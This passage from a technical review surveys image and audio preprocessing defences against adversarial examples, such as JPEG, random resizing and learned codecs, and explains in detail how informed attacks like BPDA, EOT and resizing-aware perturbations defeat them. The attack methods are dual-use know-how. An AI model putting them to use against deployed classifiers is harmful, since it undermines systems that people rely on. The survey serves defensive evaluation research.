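In the first experiment, the researchers attacked the ordinary network and added the preprocessing only at test time. Without preprocessing, the attacks succeeded on nearly every picture. The network correctly classified 40–60% of attacked pictures with cropping, and 30–40% with total variation minimisation or quilting. Cropping had an advantage because ResNet-50 had been trained on randomly cropped and rescaled pictures. Quilting also considerably reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures.

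The researchers then trained a separate network on pictures transformed by each method and tested it on the same attacked pictures as before. Every defence worked much better, and quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks. In another test, they combined cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting with a different network, Inception-v4. This combination correctly classified 75% of unattacked pictures and 70–72% of pictures attacked using ResNet-50. These are the study's best results, but the attacker had access to neither the preprocessing step nor the weights of the network that classified the pictures.

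In a harder test, the attacker had access to the retrained networks but still not to the preprocessing. JPEG and 3-bit colour were weak defences here. A likely reason is that a network trained on compressed images relies on detail that survives compression, so an attack on that network tends to produce changes that also survive it. The other three methods worked better. The table gives each method's accuracy at a perturbation strength of 0.06, along with the accuracy of a network adversarially trained on FGSM examples from several models.

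| Attack | Cropping | Total variation minimisation | Quilting | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 66% | 70% | 80% |
| FGSM | 50% | 31% | 40% | 69% |
| Iterative FGSM | 44% | 41% | 33% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 45% | 45% | 35% | 2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41% | 48% | 31% | 22% |

The preprocessing methods appear far stronger than adversarial training against the last three attacks. However, the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network and only part of each of the other systems, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge favours their methods. They expected total variation minimisation and quilting to resist informed attackers too, because both involve random choices and are difficult to differentiate. Informed attackers later defeated both, and Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) defeated cropping in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial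 Samples*.

### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed a defence that discards hardly any detail. It resizes a 299×299 picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels per side, then places it at a random position on a black 331×331 background. A picture resized to s pixels per side has (332 − s)² possible positions, so there are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence needs no retraining and very little computation.

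The test of random resizing and padding used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack or a defence was 100%. The defence alone reduced this to 97.3% for Inception-v3 and to between 98.3% and 99.3% for the other networks. The table shows the accuracy of Inception-v3 under attack.

| Attack | No defence | Random resizing and padding, unaware attacker | Enlargement by one pixel | Random resizing and padding, attacker prepares for 21 combinations |
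|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 33% | 65% | 56% | 41% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 33% | 52% | 51% | 33% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 97% | 98% | 63% |

The one-pixel experiment used 500 of the pictures, already enlarged to 330×330. The researchers computed the perturbations at that size and then enlarged the pictures to 331×331. This small, fixed change defeated nearly every DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attack, so the defence needed neither randomness nor a large change in size to work against an unaware attacker.

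Xie and colleagues thought it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 combinations at once, so they gave a partly informed attacker 21 of them, made from five sizes and up to five positions for each size. The attacker looked for one perturbation that worked on all 21. On 500 pictures with newly drawn random combinations, this attack reduced accuracy under Carlini–Wagner from 97% to 63%. An adversarially trained network did better, at 86%. Preparing for less than 0.2% of the combinations was enough to weaken the defence considerably, and fully informed attackers later defeated it.

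The defence became well known through the 2017 NeurIPS competition. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it scored 0.924 against 156 attacks and came second among 107 entries, while adversarial training alone scored 0.773 and came 56th. The competition version resized images to between 310 and 330 pixels, sometimes flipped them, and averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the contest report, lists among the defence's advantages that it needs little computation and works with other defences. The defence was one of the four leading entries that later proved vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations.

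### Downsampling speech

A sound recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold frequencies up to 8 kHz, and halving the sampling rate removes everything above 4 kHz. *CommanderSong* (2018), which hid voice commands in songs, found that cutting the rate by 30% reduced the attack's success to 0% for audio files and 8% for songs played aloud. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, halved the rate and then restored it, which reduced an attack on a classifier of one-word commands from 84% success to 3.2%. In their test on full speech recognition, an informed attacker succeeded on 92% of recordings from one collection and 90% from another, although the perturbation's peak amplitude was about five times as large. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used downsampling to detect attacks, flagging any recording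 whose transcript changed too much after the rate was lowered and restored. Detection was 100% accurate against unaware attackers who wanted a particular transcript, but only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, against an informed attacker, who needed a perturbation about four times as large as on an undefended system. An attack that isn't designed for a specific defence may also survive if it uses frequencies that the recogniser needs. *ALIF* (2024) concentrated its changes in the range of speech and still succeeded 39% of the time after downsampling to 12 kHz.

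### Whether an attack carries over

In every test against an unaware attacker, the researchers optimised the perturbation for one pipeline and scored it on another. Accuracy therefore depended on how well the attack transferred, which varies with the attack as well as the defence. On the undefended Inception-v3, Carlini–Wagner left 0% of pictures correctly classified, while FGSM at ε = 10 left 33%. With random resizing and padding, accuracy was 97% under Carlini–Wagner but only 52% under FGSM. Xie and colleagues explain that iterative attacks such as Carlini–Wagner fit the original network too closely to transfer.

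JPEG remains a common baseline in 2026, now often for models that combine images and language. *PDA* (2026), which proposes a text-based defence for such models, reports that JPEG raised accuracy under attack from 0.25 to 0.51 on one benchmark and from 0.45 to 0.68 on another. JPEG helped less in *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which uses perturbations designed to transfer between models. Across eight models, JPEG reduced the attack's average success from 43% to 29%.

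*DRIFT* (2026) tested adversarial patches on models that control robots. It placed a patch in the images the models received and measured the attack's success as the proportional fall in completed tasks. With JPEG compression at quality 50, success was 2% when the attacker ignored the compression and 28.7% when the attacker included it in the optimisation. The 2% figure measures only how well a patch optimised on uncompressed images works after compression.

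## Why an attacker who accounts for the resizing gets through

An attacker who knows how the photograph will be resized can decide how the smaller image should change, then work out which changes to the photograph will produce that result, rather than relying on a perturbation that happens to survive the resizing.

### Averaging and the ℓ∞ budget

Suppose software shrinks a photograph x by averaging blocks of k×k pixels, and a classifier f takes the smaller picture y as input. Suppose also that adding some perturbation η to y makes f give a wrong answer, and that no value in η is larger than ε in magnitude. The attacker adds the value of η at each pixel of y to all k² pixels of the matching block in x. Each block's mean changes by exactly that value, so f receives y + η, and no pixel of x changes by more than ε.

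The attacker can't do better than this, because the mean of k² numbers between −ε and +ε also lies between −ε and +ε. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can therefore make the same changes to the small picture by editing the photograph as by editing the small picture directly, so the whole pipeline has the same robust accuracy as the classifier on small pictures.

The defender gains a small advantage only in blocks that contain pixels already nearly black or white. With k = 4, for example, a block has 16 pixels. If four of them are at 255, an attacker with a budget of 8 can brighten only the other twelve, so the mean rises by at most 6 instead of 8.

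The result also covers shrinking a picture and then enlarging it. The enlarging step is a fixed calculation that uses only the small picture, so it can count as the first layer of the classifier. The pipeline is then averaging followed by a classifier of small pictures.

A classifier of small pictures may still be harder to attack than one of large pictures, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found. In that case the pipeline is harder to attack too, but the averaging itself adds no protection. The attacker can't use fine patterns such as the pixel-by-pixel checkerboard, however. Block-wide changes are coarser, and people may notice them more easily at the same ε.

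### What a change costs under the ℓ2 measure

Let r be the row of D that holds the kernel weights for one output pixel. A change δ to the photograph moves that output by r·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r·δ is never larger than ‖r‖₂‖δ‖₂, so moving the output by η costs at least

‖δ‖₂ = η/‖r‖₂.

The attacker achieves this minimum by changing each pixel in proportion to its weight, with δ = ηr/‖r‖₂². For averaging, r contains k² weights of 1/k², so ‖r‖₂ = 1/k and ‖δ‖₂ = kη.

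With k = 4, an 896×896 photograph shrinks to 224×224. To raise one pixel of the smaller image by 8 levels, the attacker can add 8 to each of the 16 original pixels averaged into it. This change has an ℓ2 size of √(16 × 64) = 32, or four times 8. If the attacker changed only one of the 16 pixels, it would have to rise by 128, which has an ℓ2 size of 128.

The attacker needs a perturbation four times as long in ℓ2 on the photograph because the photograph has 16 times as many values as the small picture. If the root-mean-square brightness is 128, the ℓ2 length of the small colour picture is about 50,000 and that of the photograph is about 199,000. Changing every small pixel by 8 requires a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 3,100 on the small picture and 12,400 on the photograph, which is 6.25% of the image's length in both cases. In an experiment that uses the same ℓ2 budget for both sizes, this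 difference in scale would look like robustness.

Other kernels have different costs. The table gives the smallest ℓ2 change that moves one output pixel by 8 levels at k = 4.

| Method | Pixels that contribute | ‖r‖₂ | ℓ2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Bilinear, fixed kernel | 4 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Bicubic, fixed kernel | 16 | 0.64 | 12.5 |
| Area averaging | 16 | 0.25 | 32 |
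| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 64 | 0.16 | 49 |

With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker needs a perturbation no larger in ℓ2 norm than one made directly to the small picture. Because the photograph's ℓ2 norm is four times that of the small picture, the perturbation is only a quarter as large relative to the image. Fixed-kernel bicubic resizing also helps the attacker under the ℓ∞ norm. Its weights along each axis are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can move an output pixel by 1.56ε by darkening the pixels with negative weights and brightening the rest.

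Anti-aliasing works against the attacker because neighbouring windows overlap, so a change meant for one output pixel also affects the pixels around it. With the anti-aliased bilinear kernel, an attacker can create a checkerboard in the small picture with a strength of at most ε/4. A uniform change still passes through at full strength, so the overlap hinders only attacks that need the finest patterns of the small picture.

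Sitawarin and colleagues built this calculation into an attack that sees only the system's labels. They first shrank the photograph themselves and ran an ordinary attack on the small picture, which the system's own resizing step then left unchanged. When the attack had found an adversarial small picture y′, they calculated the smallest matching change to the photograph in one step, as

δ = D⁺(y′ − y),

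where D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D, a standard way to find the shortest solution when many would work.

The tests used 1,024×1,024-pixel images, which the system shrank to 224×224. HopSkipJump, a standard label-only attack, needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.6 on a classifier without a resizing step. The table shows the average change it needed when the system resized the images first.

| Resizing method | Unaware attack | Attack that accounts for resizing |
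|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |

The cost formula explains these results well. For a fixed bilinear kernel, averaging over the positions of the output pixels at this scale predicts a cost 1.57 times that of attacking the small picture. Sitawarin and colleagues measured ratios between 1.55 and 1.67 across the seven attack settings they tried.

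### The directions left for the classifier and the attacker

Jetley and colleagues tested down-and-up resizing on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network that takes 227×227-pixel pictures. They computed DeepFool perturbations for the original network on 2,000 randomly chosen pictures, then shrank the attacked pictures and enlarged them again with bicubic resizing before passing them to the network. They repeated the test with the same perturbations multiplied by factors of up to ten.

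| Shrunk to | Accuracy without attack | Fooling rate, original perturbation | Doubled | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shrunk | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Resizing to 100 pixels cut the fooling rate from 100% to 41.65% and lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. It removed only about 40% of the average perturbation's ℓ2 length, which was enough to undo many of DeepFool's minimal perturbations. Multiplying the perturbations by ten raised the fooling rate to 88.30%. Their average length before resizing was then still only about 2.4% of the picture's, so most would still be hard to see.

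Jetley and colleagues define the fooling rate as the percentage of pictures whose predicted label changes. A picture that the network had already misclassified therefore counts as fooled if it receives a different wrong label, so a fooling rate of 41.65% does not imply a robust accuracy of 58.35%. The definition also doesn't specify whether the new label is compared with that of the untouched picture or the resized one. If it is compared with that of the untouched picture, resizing to 100 pixels must alone change the label of at least 9.65% of pictures, because accuracy falls by that much without any attack. This could explain why the original perturbations had a higher fooling rate at 100 pixels than at 200, even though the stronger resizing removed more of them.

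The attacker in this table doesn't know about the resizing and only uses a larger perturbation. To design an attack that accounts for the resizing, Jetley and colleagues shrank a large set of DeepFool perturbations to 100 or 120 pixels per side. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of data, to identify the directions that remained. These covered everything the network could still use to classify images after resizing. When they restricted DeepFool to these directions, it found smaller perturbations than before, and they report that the attack was as effective as on the original network.

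This fits their broader finding that networks are vulnerable along the directions they use to classify. In another experiment, they kept only the part of each picture that lay along a chosen set of directions, and restricted DeepFool to the same directions. DeepFool needed only small perturbations when people could recognise the objects in the resulting pictures, and large ones when the pictures were hard to recognise.

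The same reasoning applies to resizing. Neither the network nor the attacker can use a direction that D removes, but the attacker can move the picture along any direction that D keeps and that affects the network's answer.

This argument is convincing for an unchanged network with a resizing step added in front of it. It does not determine how large a perturbation an attacker needs in a given direction, which training can change. Adversarial training increases the required size without discarding any of the image.

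### Attacking through a rounding step

Most attacks with full access to a network use its gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the classifier's error. Resizing doesn't interfere with this, because by the chain rule the gradient for the photograph is the gradient for the small picture multiplied by Dᵀ, the transpose of D. With averaging, every pixel in a block receives the same gradient. An ℓ∞ attack such as PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves the whole block in the same direction and finds the block-wide changes without being designed to. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), likewise notes that an attacker can treat cropping and rescaling as part of the network.

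JPEG compression and reduced colour depth differ from resizing because they round values. A rounded value stays constant as its input changes, then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a standard attack no direction to move in. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient, one of several kinds of obfuscated gradient. Adversarial examples still exist, but the usual gradient-based search fails to find them.

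Their solution is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real preprocessing step g when computing the classifier's answer, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Since a compressed picture looks much like the original, the simplest approximation is to pretend that g does nothing at all. The gradient then becomes

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

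Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels, spaced 17 apart. A pixel with the value 105 rounds to 102, as does every value from 94 to 110, so the true gradient is zero. But the classifier's gradient at 102 may show that a brighter pixel would increase the error. An attacker who follows that gradient in steps of 2 moves the pixel to 107, 109 and then 111, which rounds to 119. Changing the pixel by 6 has then changed the classifier's input by 17.

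The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack on an undefended network. The attacker must also use the real g when computing the network's output. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation for both the output and the gradient made the attack far less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

An attacker can also write a smooth version of the preprocessing step itself. In 2017, Shin and Song did this for JPEG by replacing ordinary rounding with

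round(x) + (x − round(x))³.

At x = 2.3, this gives 2.027 instead of 2, and its slope is 0.27 instead of zero. The result stays close to real JPEG compression, but the attacker can use the slope to work out which way to change each wave.

Sitawarin and colleagues used Shin and Song's version in label-only attacks on a system with JPEG compression at quality 60. HopSkipJump needed an average ℓ2 change of 9.2 when it ignored the compression and 1.5 when it accounted for it. It needed 3.6 without any compression, so compression helped the attacker who accounted for it. A likely reason is that rounding can enlarge a change as well as remove it, as in the example of the pixel at 105. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, compression made one attack easier (25.1 instead of 32.2) and another slightly harder (21.0 instead of 19.1).

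### Attacking through random choices

A random defence presents a different problem, since the attacker doesn't know which version of the picture the network will receive. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, looks for a perturbation that works on average. At each step, the attacker draws several random transformations t, computes the gradient for each, and follows the mean. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

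∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

The attacker doesn't need to list every possible transformation, just as a pollster doesn't need to ask every voter.

Athalye et al. applied both methods to the defences of Guo et al. and Xie et al., using an Inception-v3 network and 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. For each picture, the attack had to make the network give a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing just any error.

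Among Guo and colleagues' defences, EOT alone defeated random cropping, and BPDA alone defeated JPEG and reduced colour depth. Total variation minimisation and image quilting required both methods. In the original tests, the strongest of these defences kept more than 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation size, about 1% of the picture's ℓ2 length. The new attack reduced this to 0% at the same size.

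The strongest attack in the original study of random resizing and padding left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack's perturbations were overfitted to the 21 fixed combinations of size and position it used. They drew new combinations at every step instead, which reduced accuracy to 0% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified all ten random versions of the picture.

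These two were among nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that Athalye and colleagues examined. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The paper lists signs that an attack has failed because it lacked a good gradient. For instance, a single-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or accuracy may stay above zero even when the attacker can change the picture without limit.

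*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that the random defences were even weaker than this, by repeating several of the attacks with only one random version of the input per step. The original attacks on the defences of Guo and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues each used 30,000 gradient computations, from 1,000 steps with 30 random versions per step. With one version per step, 1,000 computations gave a success rate of 99.0% against Guo's defence, and 200 gave 100% against Xie's. This works because an ordinary iterative attack uses a new random version at every step, so it already averages over the randomness.

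More randomness would make the averaging harder, but it would also make the classifier less accurate. Defenders usually respond by training the network on randomly transformed pictures until it classifies a picture the same way whichever transformation is applied. Gao and colleagues point out that this training undoes the defence, because an attacker can ignore the random step if the network gives the same answer with and without it.

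They prove this for a simple problem with two classes. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and the classifier chooses a class by the number's sign. The defence adds a random amount with a mean of 1. The table gives the results of their formulas when the random amount has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can change the input by 0.5.

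| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random step added | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Classifier adjusted to the random step | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Adjusted, with a majority vote over many random draws | 84% | 82% | 69% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the third column, where the random step seems to help until the defender restores the lost accuracy. The last column measures robustness over all inputs, and there the random step never helps in this example. It causes so many errors of its own that the model gets fewer inputs right under attack than it would with no defence.

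They found the same pattern in trained networks defended by BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations chosen from 25 types. They used up to six transformations at a time on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training on transformed pictures raised the network's accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Mucsányi and colleagues still rank BaRT among the best defences of 2023, because it had withstood EOT with 10 or 40 samples in its original tests. But Gao and colleagues report that a more elaborate attack had already broken it by 2023.

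Combining several weak defences doesn't solve the problem either. Das and colleagues recommended using their JPEG system, Shield, as one of several layers of defence. In 2017, He, Wei and colleagues studied such combinations, including feature squeezing, which smooths a picture or reduces its colour depth and treats the picture as suspicious if the network's answer changes too much. Smoothing works well against attackers who don't know about it. In tests by Sharad and colleagues on ImageNet, taking the median of each 2×2 group of pixels raised average accuracy across nine attacks from 3% to 68%. But an informed attacker can look for one perturbation that gives the same wrong answer before and after squeezing. He, Wei and colleagues showed that such attacks succeed, and Athalye and colleagues cite their work as evidence that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

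Randomness does make the attack harder. Sharad and colleagues attacked several defences on 100 ImageNet pictures. Without randomness, fewer than 20 steps were enough to make the network assign a probability of 0.8 to the attacker's chosen label. With random cropping, reaching a probability of 0.6 took between 20 and 50 steps, depending on crop size. One defence, which added random noise to every pixel before reducing the colour depth, required 140 steps and a larger perturbation at its strongest setting. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this could be enough protection against an attacker who has to work in real time. Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness, since a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. A few hundred extra steps make little difference to an attacker who can prepare a picture in advance.

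### If the attacker doesn't know the pipeline

BPDA and EOT assume that the attacker has a copy of the preprocessing step, or at least knows how it works. A defence may do better against an attacker who has neither advantage. Athalye and colleagues note that image quilting, for example, might be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. In label-only tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, attacks that didn't account for the preprocessing stopped improving after about 10,000 queries and never caught up with those that did.

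An attacker can usually find out how the defender resizes images. Sitawarin and colleagues' method starts by finding two pictures that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both pictures are so close to a class boundary that almost any further change is likely to alter one of the labels.

The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step, such as bilinear resizing to 224×224, and alters both pictures in ways that this step would remove completely. For resizing, these are changes in the null space of D. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so the labels don't change. If it is wrong, part of the change reaches the classifier and will probably alter a label. The attacker repeats the test until a wrong conclusion is unlikely, and tries another guess if this one fails.

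Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine-learning models. They sampled ten ImageNet classifiers for each experiment.

| What the attacker has to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| Resizing to one of the commonly used sizes | 49 |
| The size of a central crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70 |

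Even 632 queries is few compared with the roughly 10,000 that an attack on a single picture can use, and the attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once. Limiting the number of queries would make the preprocessing harder to identify. Randomising it would also help, because the labels of the two test pictures would then vary between queries. Gao and colleagues agree that random steps help against attackers who have few queries or know little about the transformations, but add that an attacker with enough queries may still work out which transformations the system uses and average over them, unless the defender keeps changing them.

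Keeping the resizing method secret offers little protection because there are few common methods to choose from. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which studies attacks that transfer between models, describes the same weakness. It proposes instead encrypting each 16-byte block of a file with a secret key before the classifier reads it. Identical blocks still produce identical results, so a classifier can learn from the encrypted data, but an attacker without the key can't reproduce the preprocessing. A key also fits Kerckhoffs' principle because the defender can replace it if it leaks.

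An attacker who never learns how inputs are preprocessed can also use a larger perturbation, as in Jetley and colleagues' test, or a low-frequency one, as Sharma and colleagues did. Hidden preprocessing protects against such attackers only as long as the perturbation has to stay very small.

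## Whether learned compression and multi-resolution models do better

JPEG and down-and-up resizing apply the same fixed rules to every picture. Some newer defences learn from data instead, either by compressing pictures with neural networks or by training a classifier to use several downsampled copies of a picture at once. Researchers who developed these defences reported substantial robustness against informed attackers, but stronger attacks have since lowered the figures for both approaches by different amounts.

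### How a learned codec rebuilds a picture

A codec is a program that encodes a picture in compact form and decodes it again. In a learned codec, an encoder network turns the picture into an array of numbers called latents. The codec rounds these to whole numbers, which loses information, and stores them using fewer bits for more probable values. A decoder network then builds a new picture from the rounded latents.

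Training has to balance the size of the file against two measures of quality. *Keep It Real* writes the quantity to minimise as

L = L_rate + λD − βR.

L_rate estimates the number of bits. The distortion D is the average difference between an original and its reconstruction, such as the mean squared error. The realism R measures how closely the reconstructions, taken as a group, match the statistics of natural photographs. The weights λ and β set the relative importance of these terms.

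Low distortion and high realism conflict once the codec has discarded some detail. Suppose a patch of grass consists of one-pixel stripes with brightness 90 and 110, and the latents record that there are stripes but not which brightness comes first. A decoder that outputs a uniform 100 is wrong by 10 at every pixel, a mean squared error of 100. A decoder that picks an order at random produces a patch that looks like grass, but half the time it is wrong by 20 at every pixel, so its mean squared error averages 200.

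The codecs Hyperprior and ELIC are designed for low distortion. HiFiC trains its decoder against a second network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, which encourages the decoder to fill in plausible texture. MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable parameter, β, that controls how realistic their pictures look.

*Keep It Real* suggests that realism might protect a classifier because realistic pictures contain fewer compression artefacts, which can cause errors, and because the invented texture may hide what remains of a perturbation. But these codecs are deterministic, so the same latents always produce the same texture, and an informed attacker can treat the codec as extra layers of the classifier. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing learned codecs, found that small perturbations disturb generative codecs more than other kinds. It suggests that their latents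 describe the picture as a whole, so a small change can alter the entire reconstruction. That finding concerns picture quality rather than classification.

### The first tests of learned codecs

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared JPEG at quality 25 with two learned codecs, ELIC and HiFiC, set to use less than a fifth as many bits as JPEG. Most of the tests used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and ViT, a vision transformer. The table shows accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. Without compression, this attack left ResNet-50 at 4% accuracy and ViT at 1%.

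| Codec | ResNet-50, unaware attacker | ResNet-50, informed attacker | ViT, unaware attacker | ViT, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 99% | 22% | 65% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 32% | 97% | 23% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 22% | 98% | 10% |

The learned codecs clearly beat JPEG on ViT, but all three lost most of their effect once the attacker computed gradients through the compression step. ELIC did better than HiFiC against this attacker, although HiFiC produces more realistic images.

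Räber and colleagues found a much larger benefit when they compressed each picture several times. Five rounds of JPEG kept accuracy above 90% at the same budget, even against an attacker who computed gradients through all five. The group withdrew this conclusion a few months later in *Keep It Real*. The extra rounds had made the gradient less useful to the attacker without making adversarial examples any rarer. On full ImageNet, a ten-round JPEG defence kept 59% accuracy against an attack that computed gradients through all ten rounds, but only 7% against an attack that computed them through one.

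### Testing whether realism resists an informed attacker

*Keep It Real* also tested the codecs against a wider range of attacks on ImageNet. One was PGD with the codec's own gradient. Two used BPDA; one computed the gradient as if the codec left the image unchanged, and the other used the gradient of a U-Net trained to imitate the codec. Another attack ignored the classifier and tried to distort the reconstruction as much as possible. For MRIC and CRDR, the researchers also tried gradients from the same codec at other realism settings. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

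| Codec | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 16.30% | 8.60% | 2.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80% | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
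| MRIC, high realism | 63.06% | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |

An unaware attacker would have produced a different ranking. At 4/255, JPEG kept 66% accuracy against such an attacker and high-realism CRDR only 60%.

The best evidence that realism improves robustness comes from comparing one codec, CRDR, at different realism settings. Raising its realism more than doubled its robust accuracy at 4/255. Some of that gain reflects higher accuracy on unattacked images, which rose from 46% to 62%. But the share of that accuracy retained under attack also rose, from 35% to 56%.

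Comparisons between codecs are less clear. HiFiC did far better than Hyperprior, but Hyperprior hardly affects accuracy on unattacked images, which suggests that it also discards much less detail. ELIC, which was not trained for realism, did better than HiFiC at a perturbation budget of 4/255 but worse at the larger budgets.

### Ten steps and four hundred

The main weakness of these figures is that most of the attacks took only ten steps. The researchers repeated the PGD attack on CRDR with more steps, using 5,000 pictures.

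| PGD steps | High realism, ε = 4/255 | Low realism, ε = 4/255 | High realism, ε = 8/255 | Low realism, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 16.24% | 24.36% | 8.56% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.24% | 8.86% | 2.42% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 7.68% | 6.46% | 1.52% |

At 16/255, the accuracy of high-realism CRDR fell from 13.86% to 1.30%. The headline figure of 21.18% at 8/255 is more than three times the accuracy that remains after a longer attack. At 4/255, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point between 200 and 400 steps, so this particular attack had nearly converged. High-realism CRDR was still more than twice as accurate as the low-realism version.

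*Keep It Real* concludes that the advantage of realism is not due to gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients, but its checks support a weaker conclusion. One check raised the budget to a level where the attack should succeed. With 400 steps at 16/255, PGD defeated JPEG and CRDR but left Hyperprior at 78%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers gave almost the same result, so its gradient was useless, and the U-Net attack then broke it. PGD's success against CRDR shows that CRDR's gradient is not completely useless, but a partly misleading gradient could still be good enough at 16/255 and fail at 4/255.

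The researchers also measured how bumpy the classifier's loss was around attacked pictures. Its standard deviation was 0.05 for the classifier alone, 0.33 with low-realism CRDR and 0.32 with high-realism CRDR. CRDR therefore makes the attacker's search harder at both settings, but higher realism does not seem to add to the difficulty.

Attacks using borrowed gradients, however, suggest that realism does hide some of the gradient. Against low-realism CRDR at 8/255, the codec's own gradient worked best. Against high-realism CRDR, the gradient from a much less realistic setting worked slightly better than the codec's own, leaving 21% accuracy instead of 24%. When the researchers applied CRDR several times in a row, attacks that went through fewer rounds than the defence also worked better. The researchers acknowledge that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent.

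The number of attack steps may explain another result that looks like gradient masking. At 16/255, the U-Net attack reduced the accuracy of high-realism CRDR to 8%, while PGD with the true gradient reduced it to 14%. But the U-Net attack took 100 steps and PGD took ten. With 100 steps, PGD reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

MRIC has the highest accuracy at 4/255 but was tested the least. The researchers attacked it only with PGD, using its own gradient or one from another realism setting, and left it out of the 400-step test, along with HiFiC and ELIC. If longer attacks reduced MRIC's accuracy in the same proportion as CRDR's, its 39% would fall to about 21%. No one combined the 400-step attack with gradients from another realism setting, so even CRDR's 19% is only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack.

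### Later attacks on compression and purification

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) again found that JPEG fails against informed attackers. It tested defences for AI agents that read pages as images. With JPEG at quality 60, accuracy was 40% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. The test used only 60 pages, so both figures are uncertain, but their 95% intervals do not overlap.

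Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked purifiers, which try to clean a picture before it is classified. They computed perturbations against one diffusion purifier, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a neural network, and applied them to eight other purifiers without querying or adapting to those purifiers. At 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The eight were two blurring filters, JPEG and five diffusion purifiers, so the result does not directly show how CRDR or MRIC would do. Perturbations may also transfer between learned codecs, according to the survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026).

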